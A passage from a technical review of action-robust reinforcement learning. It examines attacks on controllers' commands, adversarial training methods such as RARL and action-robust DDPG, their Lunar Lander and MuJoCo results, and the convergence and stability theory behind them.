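Executed commands also cause a numerical problem. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a drawn command one standard deviation from the mean reaches PPO's 20 per cent limit on changes in probability when the mean moves by about 0.02. An attack of size 1 puts the executed command eleven standard deviations from the mean, where a movement of 0.002 is enough, so most updates would hit the limit almost immediately.

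Researchers who use safety filters, which replace dangerous commands with safe ones before execution, face the same choice between learning from drawn actions and executed ones. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) expect drawn actions to suit on-policy methods such as PPO, which learn only from what the current policy does. Executed actions may suit off-policy methods such as DDPG, which can learn from actions of any origin. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid robot's PPO policy through a filter, using the probabilities of the drawn actions and the returns from the filtered ones, and the policy adapts to the filter's interventions.

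Adapting to interventions is a disadvantage if they will later stop. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains policies that will eventually run without their filter, so they learn from the safe actions that were executed. Otherwise, they could overvalue unsafe proposals whose consequences the filter had prevented. A policy trained against attacks has a similar problem if it is mostly not under attack once deployed.

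Drawn commands are therefore the natural choice for Tan and colleagues' purpose, but MAS adds a complication, because the attack depends on the policy that is learning. The following calculation is an inference from their algorithm. Suppose one command has mean μ and a small spread σ, and the attack always uses its full budget of 1. MAS pushes each draw further from the mean, so the machine executes roughly μ + 1 half of the time and μ − 1 the other half. If g(a) is the expected return after executing a, the policy's expected return J has the slope

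J′(μ) ≈ ½ [ g′(μ + 1) + g′(μ − 1) ]

but a policy gradient method that credits drawn commands follows

(0.4 / σ) · [ g(μ + 1) − g(μ − 1) ]

This estimate treats the attack as a fixed part of the environment, but the attack changes with the policy's mean. Danskin's theorem, which Tan and colleagues cite for classifiers, justifies ignoring this change if the perturbation is the worst one available, but a perturbation that follows the policy's density may not be the worst.

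*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares two ways of learning through a safety filter. One treats the filter as part of the unknown environment, and the other treats it as part of the policy and passes gradients through it. Applying the second approach to MAS would account for the attack's movement, but Tan and colleagues do not describe doing this.

### The Lunar Lander experiment

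Tan and colleagues tested the method only on the continuous version of Lunar Lander. They set the attack budget to 1, which is half of a command's range and about the smallest per-step budget at which MAS had a visible effect in 2019. For each of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, they trained seven agents from different random seeds for 15,000 episodes, attacking at every step. The actor and critic shared most of their network, and a bonus for randomness encouraged exploration.

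The table gives average rewards with standard deviations. Each trained policy faced only the kind of attack it had trained against.

| Policy | No attack | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.21 ± 0.74 | 0.74 ± 1.33 | 0.60 ± 1.10 |
| Trained against ℓ1 attacks | 2.21 ± 0.54 | 2.39 ± 0.47 | not tested |
| Trained against ℓ2 attacks | 1.74 ± 0.63 | not tested | 2.00 ± 0.61 |

These figures look like the task's usual points divided by 100. According to Tan and colleagues, a score between 2.5 and 3.0 means the craft lands on the pad and shuts off its engines. Between 1.0 and 2.5, it lands but leaves an engine running and keeps losing reward. Below 1.0, it has crashed or flown out of the frame. The upper two bands differ because, in the simulator's source code (*lunar_lander.py*), the craft earns the final 100 points only when it has come to rest, which a running engine can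 prevent.

Training gave the policy large protection against the attack it was trained on. Under ℓ1 attack, it raised the average by 1.65, which is more than the standard deviation of either policy. The averages still combine different outcomes. Tan and colleagues interpret the standard policy's 2.21 as landing and turning off the engine, but by their own bands 2.21 is a landing with the engine on. No average in the table reaches 2.5, so even the best combination must include a fair number of imperfect landings.

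### How the policy could have learned to resist

Under attack, the standard policy often scored between 1.0 and 1.5, which Tan and colleagues interpret as landing but failing to turn off the engine. The engine's control range may explain this. Any main-engine command of zero or below keeps the engine off, so ordinary training gives the policy no reason to prefer −1 to −0.3. If the policy commands −0.3, an attack that adds 1 raises the command to 0.7, and the engine fires at 85 per cent power. If the policy commands −1, the same attack raises the command only to 0 and the engine stays off, so training under attack would reward the lower command.

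A policy may be able to protect full thrust in a similar way. The simulator clips incoming commands to between −1 and 1. If nothing clips them before the attack, the policy can output 2, and the craft gets full thrust even after the attacker subtracts 1. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Gaussian PPO policies whose mean lies outside the permitted range. The update rule derived above would also push the mean outside this range if thrust is better than no thrust, because the estimate keeps raising the mean until both μ + 1 and μ − 1 give full power.

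Gymnasium's description of Lunar Lander cites Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from control theory, according to which the best policy fires the engine at full throttle or turns it off. This strategy is poor for many other machines, so Lunar Lander may be an unusually easy task for learning robustness. A walking robot, for example, can't rely on it when a joint needs a moderate torque.

The side boosters are harder to protect because a push of 1 to a command of 0 turns one of them on at full power. MAS pushes hardest on the command with the narrowest spread, and under the ℓ1 norm it usually uses the whole budget on a single command. If the network can vary its spreads, it could therefore issue −1 for the main engine with a very narrow spread and draw the attack there, where it does no harm. Nobody has checked whether the trained policies did this, so a high score under MAS could reflect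 a weakened attack as well as a stronger policy.

### Better with the attack than without it

Both sets of trained policies scored higher under attack than without it, by 0.18 for the ℓ1 norm and 0.26 for the ℓ2 norm. These differences are well below one standard deviation, and Tan and colleagues do not report the number of test episodes. With 100 independent episodes in each condition, the ℓ1 difference would be about 2.5 standard errors; with seven episodes, it would be less than one.

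If the trained policies really did earn a higher return under MAS than with no attack, MAS was not a worst-case attack on them. An adversary that minimised the return could always choose a perturbation of zero, so it could never leave a policy better off than it would be without an attack.

The policy can come to depend on the attack because the attack is always present during training. When the attack on the cart stops, for example, the policy still applies the extra correction it learned to cancel the attack, so the cart settles at −0.2.

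In Lunar Lander, MAS pushes up or down according to the draw, so a constant correction would not help. The policy could still use the attack to turn on the main engine. For example, a main-engine command of −0.5 gives no thrust without the attack. On steps when the whole budget falls on that command, the attack raises it to about 0.5 half of the time, and the engine runs at 75 per cent power. Otherwise the engine is off. The average thrust on those steps is 37.5 per cent, which may be just enough to slow the descent.

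The network cannot easily distinguish between these situations. Its inputs do not include its previous command, so it cannot detect when the craft's movement differs from that command.

The policy's higher scores under attack suggest that Tan and colleagues credited drawn commands rather than executed ones, although gaps this small are weak evidence. Crediting executed commands would not have trained the policy to compensate for the current push, so the policy should not have come to depend on one.

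### The authors' explanations

Tan and colleagues conclude that ℓ2 attacks are harder to train against because they spread over both commands. The training results support the claim that they are harder, since the ℓ1 policies levelled off after about 4,500 episodes, while the ℓ2 policies took about 9,000 and levelled off at a lower reward. The explanation is also plausible, because an ℓ1 attack usually leaves one engine under the policy's control, while an ℓ2 attack can add 0.71 to both commands, enough to start the main engine from a command of −0.5 and a side booster from a command of 0.

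But that perturbation exceeds an ℓ1 budget of 1, because the absolute values of its components add up to 1.41. A fair test of spreading would reduce the ℓ2 budget to 0.71, so that every allowed perturbation would also meet the ℓ1 limit. The extra size made little difference to the standard policy, which scored 0.74 under one attack and 0.60 under the other, with standard deviations above 1.

The paper also concludes that adversarial training slightly reduces nominal performance, and compares this with image classifiers. The ℓ2 policies did lose performance, but the loss was 0.47, or 21 per cent, which is more than slight. The ℓ1 policies lost nothing on average, and their scores varied less than the standard policy's. The averages don't support the paper's closing claim that training sometimes improved performance without attacks. That claim may refer to the ℓ1 policies' score of 2.39, but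 they achieved it under attack.

Tan and colleagues attribute the 2.39 to exploration, suggesting that the perturbations took the policy along trajectories that the standard policy never tried, some of which earned more reward. Lunar Lander gives this idea some support. If the main-engine command has a mean of −0.5 and a spread of 0.1, almost every draw leaves the engine off, and the policy learns nothing about whether thrust would help. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same problem with safety filters, under the name action aliasing. When many commands have identical effects, training can stall for lack of a gradient. In the Lunar Lander example, MAS would push half of the draws far enough to fire the engine.

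Adaptation to the attack explains the scores better than exploration does. If the policy had only discovered better ways to land, it should also land better without the attack, but its unattacked score equals the standard policy's. Exploration may still have contributed, for example by reducing the spread of the unattacked scores from 0.74 to 0.54.

### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment lacks a comparison with a policy trained on random perturbations of the same size. This comparison matters more than usual here because the action density gives MAS little information about which direction is harmful, so the benefit could come from large disturbances of any kind. However, the direction of the MAS push depends on the sampled action, which lets PPO learn whether more or less thrust would have been better. An independent random push would make that signal noisier, so only an experiment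 can settle how the two compare.

Tan and colleagues also did not test their policies against a different attack. They could have tested each policy against the other norm without new training. They also left out LAS, the group's own stronger attack. A stronger check would optimise a new attack against each finished policy, using a learned Q-function or a trained adversary that seeks low return directly. Such an attack would not follow the policy's density, so the policy could not divert it by changing its spreads.

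Training with a single attack budget may leave a policy vulnerable to both larger and smaller attacks. A policy that holds the main engine off with a command of exactly −1 withstands a push of 1 but not one of 1.1, so protection could end abruptly just above the training budget. Smaller attacks may also cause trouble, because a policy that relies on pushes of size 1 would then get weaker ones. An attacker could exploit the same reliance by switching the attack on and off during a flight. The experiment did not test this, since it attacked either every step or none.

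Tan and colleagues leave other attack models, and whether attacks and defences transfer, to future work. Their results come from one task with two commands. The joints of a walking robot are more tightly coupled than two engines, and Lee and colleagues suggested in 2019 that this coupling, together with the larger number of commands, makes Bipedal Walker more sensitive to MAS than Lunar Lander.

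## Action robustness as a game between controller and adversary

The MAS attack derives its direction from the policy it attacks, which provides little information about what would do harm. A second learner can instead discover harmful disturbances by trial and error. Training then becomes a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Researchers had trained policies this way before Tan and colleagues' experiment, first with an adversary that pushes on the robot's body and then with one that shares control of the robot's commands.

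### A second learner that pushes the robot

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method now usually called RARL. They wanted policies trained in simulation to still work on a real robot, and reasoned that an error in the simulator acts like an extra force. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, resembles a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. A policy that withstands harmful forces should therefore cope with wrong values for friction or mass.

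Pinto and colleagues' adversary applies forces to the foot in Hopper, both feet in Walker2d, and the torso and both feet in HalfCheetah. They also considered giving it the same actions as the agent, which they compared to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. They preferred forces because a designer can aim them at weak points and let the adversary do things that the robot cannot.

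However, training against pushes does not cover every attack on actions. The force on Hopper's foot has two components, so it cannot reproduce every change to the three joint torques.

The agent and the adversary take turns training, with one frozen while the other learns. Both use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO. If the adversary never changed, the agent could learn to withstand only that adversary's attacks.

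The adversary found sensible tactics on the inverted pendulum, a pole that the agent must balance on a moving cart. When the pole was tilting, the adversary pushed it further over. When the pole was upright but the cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay under the pole.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task and then trained a new adversary against the finished policies. The RARL policies performed better than ordinary TRPO policies under these attacks and when the mass or friction changed. Without any disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah against 5,093 for TRPO, and 5,854 on Walker2d against 5,418. Scores on Hopper and Swimmer were almost equal. Pinto and colleagues warned that an adversary with too much force makes learning unstable and can prevent the agent from ever doing the task.

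### Two ways to share control

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) applies the game directly to the agent's actions. The agent and the adversary choose from the same set of actions, and a number α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's share of control.

In a probabilistic action robust Markov decision process (PR-MDP), the machine executes the agent's action a with probability 1 − α and the adversary's action b with probability α. In a noisy action robust Markov decision process (NR-MDP), it always executes a weighted average:

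u = (1 − α)a + αb

Tessler and colleagues compare the PR-MDP to someone suddenly pushing the robot, and the NR-MDP to a constant interfering force, such as the weight of an extra load. The first comparison is loose because a real push would often last longer than one step, while the adversary in a PR-MDP rarely keeps control for long. At each step, it takes control with probability α, independently of earlier steps. With α = 0.1, its chance of controlling a given run of ten steps (0.08 seconds in Hopper) is one in ten billion.

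A PR-MDP limits how often the adversary acts but not how far it can change a command, so the adversary can replace full thrust with none. An NR-MDP limits the size of the change to α(b − a), which depends on the agent's command. If commands run from −1 to 1 and α = 0.2, the adversary can move a command of 0 by up to 0.2 in either direction. It can only lower a command of 1, but by up to 0.4.

The average of two permitted commands is always permitted, so the agent cannot guarantee full thrust by commanding 2, as the policies in Tan and colleagues' experiment may have done. In Lunar Lander with α = 0.2, an agent that commands full thrust can be sure of only 0.6, which gives 80 per cent power. The agent therefore loses some control authority, which is the range of effects that a controller can guarantee whatever the adversary does. It can still guarantee that the main engine stays off, and it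 can keep the side boosters off by commanding 0, because a change of 0.2 is too small to fire them. This adversary is much weaker than the one in Tan and colleagues' experiment, which could move a command by 1.

### One number in place of a set of models

Robust Markov decision processes (MDPs) are an older way to plan under uncertainty. The designer specifies an uncertainty set containing every combination of transition probabilities and rewards that might be true, and the agent maximises its return under the worst of them. Tessler and colleagues prove that a PR-MDP is a special case of a robust MDP.

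Suppose the agent picks a in state s and the adversary's policy picks b there. The probability of reaching the next state s′ is

(1 − α) P(s′ | s, a) + α P(s′ | s, b)

The expected reward mixes in the same way as these transition probabilities. An unattacked machine could have the same probabilities and expected rewards, and the agent's expected return would be the same. Every adversary policy therefore corresponds to one model of the machine, and these models together form an uncertainty set. Finding the worst adversary is the same problem as finding the worst model in the set.

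The set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. A program can therefore work out the worst case one state at a time, as in an ordinary Markov decision process.

The designer has to choose only α, whereas earlier methods needed a list of plausible masses, frictions and so on. However, the set contains only changes that the machine's own actions could produce, a restriction that Tessler and colleagues acknowledge.

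### When the agent should act at random

In a PR-MDP, the optimal value of a state splits into two separate terms:

V(s) = (1 − α) max over a of Q(s, a) + α min over b of Q(s, b)

The agent's action appears only in the first term, so the agent should pick the action with the highest Q-value. Choosing at random cannot improve on that, which proves that a PR-MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy.

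The formula also shows that the agent becomes robust by avoiding states in which a takeover would be disastrous, because Q includes the harm from later takeovers. A walking robot might keep further from a ledge, for instance. The agent does not try to counter the adversary's current action, because its own command has no effect on the steps when the adversary takes over. This avoidance is optimal in a PR-MDP. Langlois and Everitt found the same behaviour in a version of Sarsa that learns from executed actions, where it was a shortcoming.

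In an NR-MDP, the agent's action a and the adversary's action b enter the same Q-value, Q(s, (1 − α)a + αb), so the adversary's best choice depends on the agent's. If the agent always picks the same action, the adversary can prepare for it.

Tessler and colleagues use a one-step game to prove that randomness can help the agent. Both players choose actions between −1 and 1, and the reward is u², where u is the executed action. With α = 0.2, if the agent always picks 1, the adversary picks −1, the machine executes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the reward is 0.36. Always picking −1 gives the same reward, and any fixed action in between gives less.

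Now suppose the agent picks 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the adversary picks b, the expected reward is

½(0.8 + 0.2b)² + ½(−0.8 + 0.2b)² = 0.64 + 0.04b²

The adversary can do no better than b = 0, which leaves the agent with 0.64. Any push that hurts one of the agent's actions helps the other by more.

| Game | Agent's policy | Adversary's best reply | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| NR-MDP | Always 1 | −1 | 0.36 |
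| NR-MDP | 1 or −1 at random | 0 | 0.64 |
| PR-MDP | Always 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

In the PR-MDP, the agent's action yields a reward of 1 on 80 per cent of steps and the adversary's action yields nothing on the rest, so a fixed action already guarantees an average reward of 0.8 per step.

Randomness no longer helps if the adversary sees the action the agent picked, as malicious software does when it alters a drone's command in memory. The adversary can then push 0.8 down to 0.6 or −0.8 up to −0.6, and the random policy gets 0.36 again. In a PR-MDP, seeing the agent's action doesn't help the adversary, because its own action either replaces the agent's completely or has no effect.

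### Soft policy iteration

To solve a PR-MDP, Tessler and colleagues propose soft policy iteration, which repeats three steps:

1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and compute the agent's best policy against it. The adversary is now part of the environment, so any ordinary solver will do.
2. In each state, find the action with the lowest Q-value under the current pair of policies.
3. Change the adversary's policy so that it takes these actions with probability η and otherwise acts as before.

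Of all the policies the adversary could move towards, the second step finds the one that lies furthest in the direction that lowers the return fastest. Moving part of the way towards this policy is called a Frank-Wolfe update, which is a gradient method.

After k rounds, let vₖ be the value of the two current policies in each state, and v* the value at equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. Tessler and colleagues prove that

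‖vₖ − v*‖∞ ≤ (1 − η + γη) ‖vₖ₋₁ − v*‖∞

The agent always plays its best reply, so vₖ never falls below v*, and each change to the adversary moves the value down towards it. The factor has two parts because each round replaces only a fraction η of the adversary's policy. The new part multiplies its share of the error by γ, and the rest leaves its share unchanged. With γ = 0.99, replacing the whole policy each round (η = 1) halves the error in at most 69 rounds, while η = 0.1 can take ten times as long. Tessler and colleagues expected the slower version to tolerate estimation errors better, but left the analysis of those errors to future work.

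The second step is harder for an NR-MDP. Because the two actions interact, the program would have to solve a small game in every state, and the agent may need to randomize its action. A single gradient step cannot solve these games.

### The deep version

The convergence proof requires a finite number of states and exact calculations. For simulated robots, Tessler and colleagues adapted the idea to DDPG and called the result action-robust DDPG (AR-DDPG). It trains an actor, an adversary, and one critic that estimates the return when both of them play. Both policies are deterministic. Training repeats these steps:

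1. The actor and the adversary each propose an action. The program executes one of them at random in a PR-MDP, or their weighted average in an NR-MDP. It usually adds exploration noise, and it stores the executed action with the reward and the next state.
2. The program updates the actor to raise the critic's estimate. In a PR-MDP it evaluates the actor's own action, and in an NR-MDP it evaluates the average.
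3. It updates the critic towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state, using the formulas below.
4. After N updates of the actor, it updates the adversary once to lower the critic's estimate.

The critic's targets are

PR-MDP: r + γ[ (1 − α) Q(s′, a′) + α Q(s′, b′) ]

NR-MDP: r + γ Q(s′, (1 − α)a′ + αb′)

where a′ and b′ are the actions that the actor and the adversary would choose in the next state.

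AR-DDPG stores executed actions, yet in an NR-MDP the actor can still learn to counter the adversary's current perturbation. The critic must estimate the value of the executed action, and the actor's gradient passes through the formula that averages the actor's and adversary's actions. If the adversary lowers the thrust too far, the gradient at the averaged action moves the actor toward commanding more thrust.

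The critic estimates the return against the current adversary only. If that adversary is weak, the critic will overestimate the return against a stronger one.

### Results on simulated robots

Tessler and colleagues began their 2019 experiments with a sweep of settings on Hopper. They tried five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 and between 2 and 20 actor updates per adversary update. For exploration, they compared no noise, noise on the actions, and noise on the network's parameters. They trained five policies for each combination and tested each policy for 100 episodes, with no adversary but with body masses not used in training.

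The PR-MDP behaved predictably, performing best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and worse on either side. Even without exploration noise, it beat ordinary DDPG, which suggests that the adversary's actions provide enough exploration. The NR-MDP often scored about as well, but small changes in its settings could affect the result drastically, with no clear pattern.

From this sweep they chose α = 0.1 for both models, with ten actor updates per adversary update for the PR-MDP and one for the NR-MDP, and kept these settings for the other MuJoCo tasks. On most tasks, both models beat DDPG when the mass changed, when random actions replaced some of the policy's own, and when nothing disturbed the robot. PR-MDP did better than NR-MDP on Hopper, but not on every task.

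Tessler and colleagues suggest that the improvement without disturbances comes from regularisation, with the harder objective keeping the policy from fitting its training conditions too closely. The choice of DDPG as the baseline may also have contributed. DDPG overestimates values, and the PR-MDP target would reduce this by giving some weight to the adversary's low-valued actions. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain would remain over a stronger algorithm.

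None of these tests used an optimised attack on the finished policy. Random actions are a poor substitute. In the tests reported in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023), RARL with a single adversary was relatively robust to random noise on the actions, but training against a group of adversaries gave better protection from an adversary trained to minimise each policy's reward. The 2019 results therefore show that AR-DDPG tolerates accidents better than DDPG, but not whether it resists attackers. Nie and colleagues retested both models in 2025.

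On the inverted pendulum, the PR-MDP policy trained with AR-DDPG did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings, which came from Hopper, may not suit a different task, or that the adversary may have been too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole. The second explanation fits the task well, because a falling pole quickly passes the point where the cart can bring it back upright.

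### Does the gain come from the objective or from exploration?

An adversary changes training in two ways. It alters the objectives of the critic and the actor, and it takes the robot to states that the actor would not have reached by itself. To separate these effects, Tessler and colleagues collected data with the actor alone and used the adversary only in the updates. This would also be safer on real hardware, since the robot would not execute the adversary's actions.

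The NR-MDP kept its gain under this change, and letting the adversary act during training added only a little stability. The NR-MDP's benefit therefore came from the objective. The PR-MDP lost its gain and needed both the objective and the adversary's actions.

The critic's training data may explain the difference. The PR-MDP target uses the value of the adversary's action, which can be at the opposite end of the range from the actor's. If such actions are never executed, the critic has to extrapolate their values, and the adversary will exploit its errors by picking the action with the lowest estimated value. The NR-MDP target uses the value of a weighted average of the two actions, which with α = 0.1 stays close to the actor's action, where exploration noise already supplies data.

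Tessler and colleagues also reversed the update ratio, so that the adversary learned faster than the actor. This made the policies worse, although in theory the order of play makes no difference in a PR-MDP, because the best result the agent can guarantee equals the lowest result the adversary can force. They note that the actor received fewer updates in this test, and that a fast adversary may converge too early to a poor solution.

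### Why simultaneous learning can get stuck

A year later, Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, offered an explanation for the difficulty of training in an NR-MDP. Ordinary gradient methods can come to rest at a point that is not an equilibrium. Their example is a game with one number for each player, in which the agent picks θ to maximise and the adversary picks ω to minimise

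f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω

The only equilibrium is at θ = ω = 0, where f is 0. The agent can guarantee this value by picking θ = 0. But both gradients also vanish on the curve θω = 0.5, where f is −0.25. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that if training starts with θω above 0.5, gradient ascent for the agent and descent for the adversary end on this curve.

The agent is then at the worst value of θ against that ω. A small change in either direction would help it, but the slope there is zero, so gradient updates leave θ unchanged. Random noise can move θ away from this point. Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore add noise to every update of both networks, a technique called Langevin dynamics, and look for an equilibrium between probability distributions over networks instead of between two single networks.

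Kamalaruban and colleagues compared this method with AR-DDPG's gradient training on eight MuJoCo tasks in the NR-MDP setting, with the adversary's weight at 0.1. Their policies performed better when mass and friction changed, and they succeeded on the inverted pendulum. That success is weaker evidence than it seems that the method fixed the earlier failure, because Tessler and colleagues had reported the failure for the PR-MDP. Kamalaruban and colleagues also tuned the exploration noise separately for each task, which removes the other suspected cause of the failure.

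A further test casts some doubt on how much the adversary contributes. Ordinary DDPG, trained with the same noisy updates but no adversary, produced policies that did as well as or better than those trained with an adversary and plain gradients. If noisy updates can produce the same tolerance to changed mass without an adversary, then a good score with changed mass is weak evidence that a policy has learned to resist an adversary.

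### How much data a PR-MDP requires

AR-DDPG has no guarantee on how long it must train. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides one for PR-MDPs small enough to store in a table. Its algorithm, ARRLC, starts without the rewards or transition probabilities and estimates both from episodes of H steps.

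ARRLC keeps two estimates of every Q-value, an upper one that is very probably too high and a lower one that is very probably too low. The agent takes the action with the highest upper estimate, and the adversary takes the action with the lowest lower estimate, which encourages both to try actions whose value is uncertain. At each step the program executes the adversary's action with probability α and the agent's otherwise. After each episode it updates both estimates with the new data.

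The two estimates also give a certificate for the current policy. The lower estimate bounds the policy's return against the worst adversary, and the gap between the estimates bounds how far the policy is from the best possible. The program can stop when the gap is small enough.

With S states, A actions, and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the optimal return grows as

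S A H³ / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors and for small ε. No algorithm can do better even in an ordinary Markov decision process without an adversary. To this order, then, learning to withstand a PR-MDP adversary requires no more data than learning the task. General algorithms for two-player games need more by a factor of A or H². A PR-MDP is easier because the players choose from the same actions and only one of them acts at a time, so each executed action teaches the program something about both.

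The formula describes how the number of episodes needed grows, but it is of little use for planning a training run. Cliff Walking, one of the two test tasks, has 48 squares and four moves. With H = 100 and ε = 1, the formula gives 192 million episodes before constants. Liu and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm that does not build a model of the task, but the number of episodes it needs grows as H⁵ instead of H³.

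In Cliff Walking, the agent walks along the edge of a cliff to a goal, and the test adversary sometimes moves it one square towards the drop. On the inverted pendulum, the adversary sometimes pushes the cart to the left. When such pushes or random actions replaced the agent's own, ARRLC earned much more reward than a similar algorithm without an adversary. Both test adversaries followed a fixed rule, so they were weaker than the adversary the theory covers. The proof does not extend to NR-MDPs or to neural networks.

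### Keeping the training game stable

The warning about overly strong adversaries has a mathematical basis. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed that RARL's alternating updates can destabilise even a very simple machine. In their example the state x is one number, and it changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = 2.7xₜ − 0.45uₜ − 0.15wₜ

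where u is the agent's action and w the adversary's. Left alone, x grows by a factor of 2.7 at every step. The agent sets u = −Kx and the adversary sets w = −Lx, so the next state is (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)x. The system is stable if the number in brackets lies between −1 and 1. The agent wants to keep the total of x² + u² − 2.0736w² low. The adversary wants it high, and the last term charges it for large pushes in place of a fixed budget.

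With K = −4.6 and no adversary, the factor is 0.63 and the system is stable. If the adversary trains alone, it keeps raising L. At about L = 2.47, the factor reaches 1, x no longer decays, and the cost becomes infinite. The adversary then has no best policy, so training fails.

A better starting policy avoids this but can fail at the next turn. With K = −6.6, the adversary settles at L = −2.56 and the system remains stable. When the agent then trains alone against this adversary, it destabilises the system itself. The adversary's charge is now 13.6x² per step, while the agent's is (1 + K²)x². Once K rises above about −3.55, the adversary's charge exceeds the agent's, so the agent gains from a larger x. This second failure could not occur in a PR-MDP or an NR-MDP, because neither charges the adversary.

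Zhang and colleagues proved that a different schedule works for linear systems with such costs. The agent must start with a policy that remains stable against its worst-case adversary. It then updates the policy in small steps, and after each step the adversary trains until it finds its best reply. The system stays stable throughout, and the policy converges to the optimum.

This schedule trains the adversary far more than the agent, which made AR-DDPG worse. The starting policy probably explains why the results differ. A newly initialised neural network cannot balance a pole even without an adversary, so a fully trained adversary would defeat it every time and leave it nothing to learn from.

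Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, tried to prevent instability by constraining both players. Their method, DICARL, uses a condition from control theory that limits how strongly a disturbance can affect a system's output. A third network estimates a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that must not rise too fast for a given size of disturbance. Whenever an update would violate the limit, a penalty moves the agent towards more stable behaviour and discourages the adversary from destabilising the system.

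The experiments covered 100 combinations of masses for two body parts and counted the combinations in which a policy failed less than 2 per cent of the time. All methods used PPO. In RARL and DICARL the adversary pushed on the body, and in the NR-MDP it altered the commands. "Random masses" means PPO trained directly on the test range of masses.

| Method | Pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
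|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| NR-MDP | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Random masses | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| DICARL | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

NR-MDP training did worse than plain PPO on three of the four tasks, whereas Tessler and colleagues had found that it usually improved on DDPG. Zhai and colleagues suggest that altering the commands of a robot with several joints may not resemble changing its mass, or that the adversary was too strong. The benefit of the NR-MDP under changed mass depends heavily on the algorithm and the settings.

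DICARL also tolerated stronger adversaries. On both pendulum tasks, RARL's performance collapsed once the adversary's maximum force passed a certain level, but DICARL's did not. The maximum force had little effect on either method in HalfCheetah, which is hard to topple.

DICARL's theory is less secure than these results. It requires a Lyapunov function that is never negative, but Zhai and colleagues train their network to predict the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average and is negative for actions below that average. The condition also limits the size of the reward signal, which makes sense if the signal measures an error but not if the robot is meant to maximize it. The penalty may mainly restrain the adversary, without guaranteeing stability. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless flew a real quadcopter with a DICARL controller.

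*Taming the Adversary* (2026) still lists an adversary that learns faster than the agent as a cause of unstable training. To address this, it scores the game by dividing the agent's accumulated cost by the accumulated squared size of the disturbances. Doubling every disturbance quadruples the denominator, so the adversary gains from doing so only if the cost more than quadruples. The adversary therefore has a reason to time its disturbances well instead of making them as large as possible, and the designer does not have to set a separate penalty or stability limit.

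## Learning a worst-case value function instead of an adversary

An adversary that learns alongside the agent needs its own training data, and it can learn too fast or too slowly for the agent to benefit. The alternative is to estimate how much an attacker could reduce the return, without training an attacker. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) did this for attacks on observations. On a walking task, its policy's return under the strongest attack was 20 per cent higher than that of the best earlier method, which trained against a learned adversary, and it needed about half as many training samples.

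Liang and colleagues' method has to work out which commands a false observation could make the policy issue before it can estimate the damage. Action attacks make this step unnecessary because the machine executes a + δ, so the attacker can reach exactly the commands within the attack budget of a. In 2025, Nie and colleagues built this simpler version into TD3 and PPO and called the results OA-TD3 and OA-PPO, with OA short for "optimal adversary-aware".

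### The minimum inside the Bellman equation

An ordinary critic learns the value of a command from the reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next command. Nie and colleagues replace the second part with the lowest value that an attack on the next command could cause. Their Bellman operator T turns one estimate Q into a new one:

(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E[ Q(s′, a′ + δ) ] ]

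The outer average is over next states s′, and the inner one is over the commands a′ that the policy might draw in s′. The command a on the left is the one the machine executes, so the attack begins at the next step. To find the value of the policy's current command under attack, the program takes one more minimum, of Q(s, a + δ) over δ.

Because every update contains this minimum, the estimate for one step includes the harm from attacks on all later steps. Suppose that in the Hopper task, an upright posture has a value of 100 without attacks and a slight lean has a value of 95, because the policy soon straightens up. Under continued attack, the upright posture is worth 70 and the lean only 20, because one more push can topple the robot. Leaning therefore lowers the value by 50 under a worst-case critic, compared with 5 under an ordinary one.

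### What the theorems guarantee

Nie and colleagues first prove that the operator is a contraction:

‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖∞ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖∞

If two value estimates differ by at most 10 anywhere, their minimums over the same perturbations also differ by at most 10, and so do their averages. Discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces the gap to 9.9. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single function from any starting point. This function gives the policy's return when the best possible adversary attacks every later command.

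The second theorem concerns changes to the policy. Let V(s) be the old policy's worst-case value in state s. Suppose that in every state

min over δ of E[ Q(s, a + δ) ] ≥ V(s)

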